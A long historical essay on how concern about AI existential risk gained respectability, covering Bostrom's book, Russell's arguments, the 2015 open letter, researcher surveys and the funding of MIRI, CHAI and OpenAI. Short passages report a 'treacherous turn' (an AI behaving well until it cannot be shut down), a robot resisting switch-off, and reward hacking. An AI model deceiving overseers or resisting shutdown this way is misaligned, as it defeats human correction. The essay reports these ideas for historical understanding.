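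Attendance at the Singularity Summits, held every year from 2006 to 2012, showed interest in the subject but not necessarily agreement with the warning. The summits put the warning in front of investors, scientists and philosophers, and DeepMind's founders used one to approach Thiel for money. The institute credited them with bringing in David Chalmers, a prominent philosopher of mind who went on to write about the singularity in academic journals. But the organisers also invited speakers who disagreed with them, a policy that Goertzel praised. Karnofsky attended and still advised donors not to give to the institute. Some people came mainly to hear optimistic predictions about the future.

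### The claim, the remedy and the speakers

Few of the detailed objections from these years disputed the danger itself. Hanson disputed it because he expected a slow and widely shared advance, which would give people time to correct their mistakes. Goertzel doubted that values are fragile and that takeoff would be sudden, and part of Karnofsky's third objection also disputed the danger. Kruel's respondents rejected the claim that AI was dangerous too, but often in a sentence or two that gave the institute little to answer.

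In his first two objections, Karnofsky assumed that an extremely powerful agent would probably be disastrous and argued that the institute's plan for making one safe would not work. Goertzel's case against safety proofs was similar. Someone could accept both arguments and become more worried about AI. But because the institute had tied its warning so closely to one research programme, criticism of the programme looked like a rejection of the warning.

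The religious comparisons, the basilisk and the theft concerned the speakers, not whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. They mattered to Karnofsky, who had to decide whether the institute would use donors' money well, and to anyone who cannot check a technical argument and has to judge the people making it. People went wrong when they used their view of the speakers to settle whether AI was dangerous, or the reverse. Outsiders could treat a deleted forum post as a reason not to worry about AI. Some of the institute's supporters made the opposite mistake. Karnofsky wrote that they had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings, and that the institute often seemed to put disagreement down to other people's inferior rationality.

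The lack of famous supporters before 2015 is harder to interpret, but it mainly showed how little contact the people giving the warnings had had with the experts best placed to assess them. Karnofsky reasoned that if the institute had argued such an important claim well, it should have won over more impressive people. That inference would be fair if many such people had examined the claim, but the institute had hardly tried to win experts over. Selman had chaired the AAAI panel, and in *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave about five years later, he recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had felt they were too alarmist.

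## How the idea became respectable, 2014 to 2017

A claim is plausible, in the social sense, when an informed person can make it in public without losing standing. A true claim can be implausible in this sense, as continental drift was in 1930, when a geologist who argued for it risked ridicule. A popular claim can be too, since millions of people believe in astrology but an astronomer who defended it would lose colleagues' respect. In 2009 the AAAI panel of leading AI researchers doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and some of its members wanted to reassure the public. In 2017 the research heads of DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI signed a statement that "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI required planning.

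The idea may have become respectable because the arguments improved, more prestigious people made them, or AI visibly progressed. Most of the famous speakers came forward before the most famous demonstration of progress, which helps to separate these explanations.

### A film, a book and some famous names

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The occasion was the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer. They warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They pointed to self-driving cars and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and repeated Good's argument that a machine could improve its own design. Few people, they complained, did serious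 research on the risks outside small non-profit institutes. They named four of these, including MIRI, so newspaper readers heard about the rationalists' organisation from the world's best-known physicist.

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that July. LessWrong's readers already knew much of the argument, including the orthogonality thesis and the claim that most goals make power useful. Bostrom set it out in scholarly form, with alternatives and objections, and admitted in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. He also added some new pieces. To analyse the speed of an intelligence explosion, he proposed a simple relation:

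rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain increases the effort available for the next one. Progress then accelerates unless further improvements become harder at least as quickly. The relation shows that Hanson and Yudkowsky needed to know recalcitrance in 2008, but nobody had measured it.

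Bostrom also answered people who, like Goertzel, wanted to build simple systems and learn from their behaviour. An AI that understood its situation might behave well while it was weak, because its makers could still shut it down, and stop behaving well once they no longer could. He called this a "treacherous turn". If he was right, an AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that its goals are good.

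Bostrom's book took the worry from the rationalist blogs to the New York Times bestseller list, as Transformer recounts. The Economist's reviewer thought that a second intelligent species on Earth deserved hard thinking even if the prospect seemed remote. But in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that greater intelligence would bring almost unlimited power, and he thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine decent ethics. Davis suggested choosing some admirable people from the past and telling the machine to do nothing they would seriously have disapproved of. Bostrom had partly anticipated this, arguing that an AI could understand exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had written. They disagreed over whether engineers could turn an instruction in ordinary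 language into a machine's goal, and in 2015 nobody could test that on a capable system.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The following month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on Reddit that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

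Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, and none of them offered a new argument. Their statements mattered because journalists reported them, and because anyone raising the subject could now cite Hawking or Gates as well as a blog. But the existing arguments had influenced Musk, at least, who compared AI with nuclear weapons in a tweet recommending Bostrom's book.

### Puerto Rico and the mild letter

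Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and kept journalists out. All three founders of DeepMind came, as did Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Christiano and Hanson also attended, along with three members of the 2009 AAAI panel, Bart Selman, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden.

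The open letter that came out of the meeting was mild. Its signatories recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty but not extinction or superintelligence, and they did not ask anyone to slow down. An attached document on research priorities covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software verification. It discussed losing control of superintelligent machines only as a long-term question, and quoted Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, on the subject.

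Hawking and Musk signed, but so did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with modern neural networks. Thousands of others followed, and Musk soon gave FLI money for research grants. LeCun signed even though he thought the fear of an AI takeover was misguided, which shows how little signatories had to believe. CNET, a technology news site, nevertheless reported that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". In January 2015 it became respectable among researchers to claim that someone should study how to make AI reliable. The rationalists' much stronger claim, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless people solved the problem first, gained respectability mainly by association.

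### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

At about the same time, "AI safety" and "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for his goal since 2001. The older phrase suggested a machine with a pleasant personality, and an academic who used it seemed to be joining his institute's project. "AI safety" sounded like a branch of engineering, and "alignment" described how well a system's objective matches what people want, which researchers could study in existing programs.

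Russell gave an argument to go with the new vocabulary in a 2014 essay for the website Edge. He wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. For example, a delivery program scored only on speed and fuel will allow any amount of noise or danger to pedestrians in return for a tiny saving, because neither affects its score. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", Russell wrote, and he compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had in 1960.

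This argument was better suited to AI researchers than most of what the rationalists had published. It used the mathematics of optimisation, which those researchers taught their students, and did not depend on an intelligence explosion or a theory of all possible minds. MIRI also changed its vocabulary, and titled its December 2014 research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

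Researchers could also connect alignment to existing techniques. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. *AI Development for the Public Interest* describes how safety researchers combined the inverse method with game theory. In the cooperative version of the problem, the human and the machine share a reward that only the human knows, so the machine does best by watching, asking and sometimes deferring. Russell and others described the aim as building "provably beneficial" machines rather than ones that merely optimise a fixed objective.

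In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei was the first author, and Christiano was another. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

- It should avoid side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- It should not "hack" its reward. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess could simply stop looking.
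- It has to learn from limited oversight, since its owner cannot check everything it does.
- It should explore safely. It may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It should cope when conditions change, because habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

*Concrete Problems* said that such accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. *Mind the Gap!* nevertheless traces the problems back to those scenarios. Side effects resemble Bostrom's paperclip maximiser on a small scale, and limited oversight corresponds to the problem of supervising a machine cleverer than its supervisors. A doctoral student could now write a thesis on one of the five problems, submit it to an ordinary conference and have reviewers judge the experiments without first deciding whether humanity was in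 danger.

The same study found 2,874 papers purely on safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. That number shows that the subject had become normal, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers accepted the original warning, since a researcher can write about reward hacking simply because it spoils a product.

### The researchers who objected

Many prominent researchers thought the celebrities were frightening people about something remote. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng, who had also been on the AAAI panel, accepted that killer robots might exist in the distant future. He thought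 nobody could do useful work on them yet, and that talking about them distracted people from the jobs AI would soon take. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to the alarmists, including Musk and Hawking.

Ng's comparison is sound if the danger is far away and people will have time to deal with it once they can see it. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival. AI companies were trying to build human-level machines, but nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. His reply addresses the assumption about time, but it cannot show that work done in 2015 would apply to the machines people eventually built. Karnofsky had raised that doubt three years earlier.

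LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, went further and disputed the danger, arguing that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In his view, humans seek power because they evolved as a social species with rivals, and a machine would have no such drive unless someone built it in. He also remarked in 2015 that most people who worried about an AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers or even computer scientists.

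Russell answered that a machine could be dangerous without a drive to dominate. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. In a public debate between the two in 2019, LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and that they would correct bad objectives as they went along. By then both men agreed that a badly chosen objective could be dangerous, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to choose a good one and whether engineers would get the chance to correct a bad one.

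In *AI Researchers on AI Risk* (2015), Scott Alexander argued that the sceptics and the worried researchers were closer than their quotations suggested. In his account, the sceptics thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic, and the worried researchers mostly agreed. This description fits Russell and LeCun in 2015, but not Ng, who saw no useful work to do, or Yudkowsky.

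### AlphaGo, Asilomar and the order of events

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that a program might do this in about a decade, but it took less than two years. Newspapers around the world covered the match, which made progress in AI obvious to people who had never read a technical paper. But Hawking, Musk and Gates had already warned about AI by then, and the letter was more than a year old.

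Earlier progress in AI may still have made people more receptive to the idea. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors and researchers noticed both events, even if most of the public did not.

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. They went further than the signatories of 2015 had. They advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, called for strict controls on systems that improve themselves, and mentioned existential risk. Hassabis of DeepMind signed, as did Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which had been founded in late 2015 partly in response to the same worries.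 LeCun signed too. None of the principles was binding, and the participants did not say how likely a catastrophe was.

Earlier history suggests that none of the three explanations is enough by itself. Turing and Wiener had great prestige when they gave their warnings, but computers could do little then, and no field grew up around the problem. MIRI had published most of its argument by 2013, and few AI researchers had responded. Rapid progress in neural networks began in 2012, but for two years the warnings still came largely from the same small circle. Progress probably made people willing to listen, and famous speakers largely determined when they did. Better arguments mattered most in universities, where researchers needed a problem to work on and Musk's opinion was of little help. Russell mattered so much because he was respected in the field and made his argument in its own terms.

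### What AI researchers said when asked

If the idea had become respectable simply because researchers came to believe it, their estimates of the danger should have risen after 2014. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom ran the first substantial survey before the change, in 2012 and 2013, questioning four groups that included the 100 most cited authors in AI. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey. AI Impacts released the 2024 results in 2026, and Alexander (2026) summarises them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

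| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question about harm | Result | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, including 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors | 31% | Long-run effect of machines that can do most human jobs | Mean chance of existential catastrophe: 18% overall, 8% among the most cited | Many had attended conferences on AGI or the theory of AI; few leading researchers replied |
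| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two leading conferences | 21% | Long-run effect of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction: 5% | Forecast dates changed greatly with the wording |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 authors from the same conferences | 17% | Chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% | Only 149 people answered this version; 27% of respondents did not finish the survey |
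| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | Same as 2022 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Asking about extinction may promote the idea |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 conference authors | Probably under 10%, since it contacted tens of thousands | Same as 2022 | Over half gave at least 10% | The wording is open to the same objections |

The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent in 2016, and again in 2023, after AlphaGo, the letters and ChatGPT. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, 70 per cent in 2023 and 72 per cent in 2024. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 also rated the problem in Russell's argument as more important than those in 2016 had. Many researchers, then, seem to have thought disaster possible before it was respectable to say so, and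 the main change was that more of them came to think the problem worth working on.

These figures differ sharply from the AAAI panel's verdict. In every survey from 2016 to 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents were more cautious about the strongest version of the claim, giving a median 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them.

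Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording and linked the survey to effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative dangers. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support the rationalists' institutions, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the invitations had described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5 per cent. Grace had also sent the 2022 invitations under different logos, including MIRI's, and the choice of logo made no clear difference to the response rate.

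Grace's reply is convincing on the main point. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent among the self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the event began. Her reply is weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents dropped out.

The precise numbers deserve less trust. In 2023 the median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified extinction or disempowerment *because people could not control AI*, although this narrower outcome cannot be more likely than AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way. The forecasts of dates were even less stable. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts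 of AI timelines?*, adds that such dates depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The surveys are good evidence of worry among people who work in AI, but they don't reliably measure the size of the danger.

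In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom had defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

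A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 4 per cent according to AI Impacts. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9 per cent saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not the main answer to an open question about what worried respondents most. These results can be reconciled with those of the 2023 survey, in which 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one. More than half of those asked also attributed other people's fears about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding of the research.

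Opinion on what to do may have moved further since. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

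## Who paid for the field and why

Donors found it easier to fund work on AI risk once researchers could discuss it without embarrassment. Before 2015 the field depended on a few wealthy supporters and several hundred small ones. By 2017 one grant-maker had promised $30 million to a single organisation. This money may have made the rationalist community a hub for the field, or it may have gone to the community because it was already one. If the money created the hub, the community would have been insignificant before the large grants, and its institutions would have received most of them. If the community was already a hub, donors would have learned of the cause through its writing, events and friendships.

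### Before the large grants

The institute's first important donor was Peter Thiel, whose foundation eventually gave it $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. According to Timelines, several of MIRI's larger donors discovered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and the Singularity Summits helped to interest Max Tegmark in AI risk before he co-founded FLI. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the payment system Ripple, gave MIRI $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency.

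In the summer of 2015 MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each. Soares (2015), its new director, called this MIRI's biggest fundraiser to date. MIRI's income that year was about $1.6 million, slightly less than it spent. The community therefore had an institute, a forum and loyal donors before any large foundation supported it. But $1.6 million could support only a small institute, and nearly everyone who gave it already agreed with MIRI.

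### Musk's ten million dollars

Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, just after the open letter on robust and beneficial AI. The institute's staff attributed the gift to the letter and quoted Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He had been warning about AI since the previous August, so he was already worried before the letter, but it may have convinced him that there were serious researchers to fund.

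FLI offered $6 million in its first round, received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, partly because Musk required FLI to spend $2 million in each of three years. Any project that lasted only one or two years would have left some of the money unused.

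Academics ran most of the projects that GiveWell singled out. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied AI's effects on the economy. Stuart Russell received about $340,000. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists only one award for a new research centre, $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom at Oxford, which was about a fifth of the round's total.

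The rationalists' own organisations received much less. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. AI Impacts got $49,310, which Grace expected to pay for a part-time researcher for a year (*New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015). MIRI's donor list shows $412,252 from FLI over MIRI's entire history, so MIRI received at most 6 per cent of the 2015 round.

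A panel of experts chose the winning proposals, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought the panel favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on safety. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell suspected that such small budgets had led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, which may be why few of the projects dealt with deep learning, the neural-network method behind most of AI's recent progress.

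### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky's case is the best evidence on whether the community's arguments or its friendships attracted the money. In 2012 he advised donors not to support the institute, but by 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said his change from sceptic to advocate was a major reason for Open Philanthropy's work on AI.

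He explained his reasons more fully in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal essay that Open Philanthropy published alongside the summary. In 2012 he had taken MIRI's lack of impressive endorsements as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at the unstated counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents.

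Karnofsky came to believe that most of the experts had not looked at the question. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing the risk. When he skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, he thought it made much the same case as MIRI, more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it was widely praised, Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and no critic Karnofsky saw used the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico then convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments.

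Technical progress also weakened his old objection. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect, whereas he had expected future AI to be fairly transparent. He also thought MIRI had become better run.

He concluded that no academic field was the natural place to look for expertise on the problem, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. A funder who believes this has a good reason to consult the community, whatever its standing elsewhere. But if no field has that expertise, no independent experts can tell the funder when the community is wrong.

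Karnofsky considered whether his friends had swayed him, and called his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy, and heard some of the community's views through him. Karnofsky's account is plausible, because he had known members of the community since 2007 without being persuaded, and he changed his mind after public events that he had predicted wrongly. But he learned what AI researchers thought partly by asking friends in the field, who may not have been typical.

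In early 2016 Karnofsky's staff tried to correct for this by contacting 35 AI researchers they had no strong relationship with, making a particular effort to find critics. Twenty-five talked to them, and fewer of these were strong sceptics than the team had expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably very sceptical declined. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question.

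### The case for spending

Karnofsky published Open Philanthropy's case for funding AI safety in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016. He judged the cause by its importance, how neglected it was, and whether money could help.

Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but thought the stakes were high enough to make up for the low odds. He also considered the cause neglected, because few organisations worked on it, most of them connected to EA, and because Musk was by then concentrating on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on that scale.

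His biggest doubt was whether money could help, since the technology might be a century away. He answered that researchers could already study problems such as a system that seizes control of its own reward signal, and that paying them would produce trained researchers even if their first results proved useless. This is a sensible reason to fund a young field, but it is hard to test, because a funder can always say that failed research trained someone. Open Philanthropy did make one prediction it could check when it funded a new centre at Berkeley. It gave even odds that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

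Karnofsky's reservations included the risk of an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers and the EA community reinforced his views. His case also differed from MIRI's. He expected progress in AI to be good on balance and thought that regulating it in 2016 would probably do harm. That year he committed mostly senior staff's time. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that it had recommended over $100 million in giving in 2016, not counting GiveWell's top charities. Its grants to MIRI and Berkeley were about 6 per cent of that.

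### MIRI, Berkeley and OpenAI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy investigated MIRI's research in unusual depth. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, all from its "agent foundations" programme, which studies highly reliable AI agents mathematically. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it related to safety. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

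Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It made the grant partly out of gratitude, because its staff and advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved something for having described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. They also valued MIRI's unusual pessimism and thought their own assessment might be wrong. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

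Open Philanthropy gave Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years. It wanted to make AI safety a normal part of computer science, and its staff had found that successful efforts to build academic fields very often included new research centres. Russell did not plan to announce the centre unless it received substantial new funding, so CHAI probably would not have opened when it did without the grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 for another five years.

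OpenAI received far more. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and help oversee safety and governance. His team reasoned that if transformative AI came early, a company at the front of the field would have much more influence than an organisation that worked only on safety.

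Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Its staff also had ties to applicants in the 2015 FLI round. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and his predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a GiveWell analyst himself. Beckstead was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, who was then helping FLI run the round and later joined Open Philanthropy. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants.

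These ties don't prove that friendship decided the grants. MIRI had friends at Open Philanthropy, yet after a severe review it received only a third of the yearly sum under consideration. Open Philanthropy's staff asked MIRI for work by its newer researchers, partly to avoid papers on which Christiano had collaborated. The OpenAI grant is harder to defend. Its main expected benefit was a good working relationship, which outsiders could not assess and people with close personal ties were likely to overrate. Most of the community's members also had no other obvious source of money, so a mistake by one group of friends would affect much of the field.

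In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased MIRI's funding sooner than planned, granting it $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that a machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical. Open Philanthropy made a further grant in 2019, recorded in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, and a larger one in 2020.

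### Cryptocurrency and FTX

Cryptocurrency investors gave MIRI a second source of large gifts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a blockchain network, as its largest contributor ever, ahead of Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, comes next and has given over $5.4 million. In May 2021 MIRI announced $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, who limited spending from the gift to $2.5 million a year until 2024.

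This money rose and fell with the market. MIRI raised $2.5 million in its fundraiser at the end of 2017, $951,817 a year later and $601,120 in 2019. Its staff later blamed the decline on several causes, including lower cryptocurrency prices and their own decision to keep most new research private, which made the work hard for donors to judge.

The Future Fund seemed likely to give more than any of these donors. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022, with plans to give at least $100 million that year to AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned. Grantees lost promised money, and some faced demands to return grants they had already received. MIRI was less exposed, and lists only $132,226 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund came too late to explain how the rationalists became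 a hub, but its collapse showed how much of the field's expected income depended on one business.

Jaan Tallinn has been a steadier donor. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where advisers recommend grants and donors pay for them. He gave MIRI $823,000 through the fund's two rounds in 2020. The fund also supplied $1.6 million in matching money for MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors contributed $1.8 million more, but the fundraiser fell well short of its $6 million target. In early 2026 two donors gave MIRI another $12.9 million, $10 million of it from Moskovitz.

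Some of the field's money is now tied to an AI company. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* identified Moskovitz and Tallinn as early investors in Anthropic, co-founded by Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have also pledged to give away much of their shareholdings. If they keep those pledges, future work on the dangers of AI may depend on Anthropic's share price.

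### How much the field grew, and whose money it was

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | MIRI | $100,000 | Matched other gifts | Timelines |
| January 2014 | Jed McCaleb | MIRI | $500,000 | In XRP | Timelines |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million | $6 million in the first round, over three years | GiveWell |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI | $1,186,000 | Added to the same round | GiveWell |
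| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 | One year | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Five years | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Three years | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million | Three years | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2017 | Over 300 donors | MIRI | $2.5 million | Included $763,970 from Buterin | Timelines |
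| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Two years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy, with Ben Delo | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Two years; $1.46 million came from Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | Timelines |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Five years | Good Ventures |
| May 2021 | Anonymous donor | MIRI | $15,592,829 | In cryptocurrency, with a yearly limit | Timelines |
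| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | $4,378,159 | In cryptocurrency | Timelines |
| By June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | LessWrong and its parent | $2 million | Fund closed that November | EA Forum |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors, with matching | MIRI | $3.4 million | $1.6 million was matching money | MIRI |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | MIRI | $10 million | None announced | MIRI |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | MIRI | $2.9 million | None announced | MIRI |

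The year 2017 allows a rough estimate of the largest funder's share. Dividing each grant evenly over its term gives, in millions of dollars:

- Open Philanthropy: 10.00 (OpenAI) + 1.25 (MIRI) + 1.11 (CHAI) = 12.36
- All donors: 12.36 + 2.00 (Musk) + 2.50 (MIRI's fundraiser) = 16.86
- Open Philanthropy's share: 12.36 ÷ 16.86 = 73 per cent

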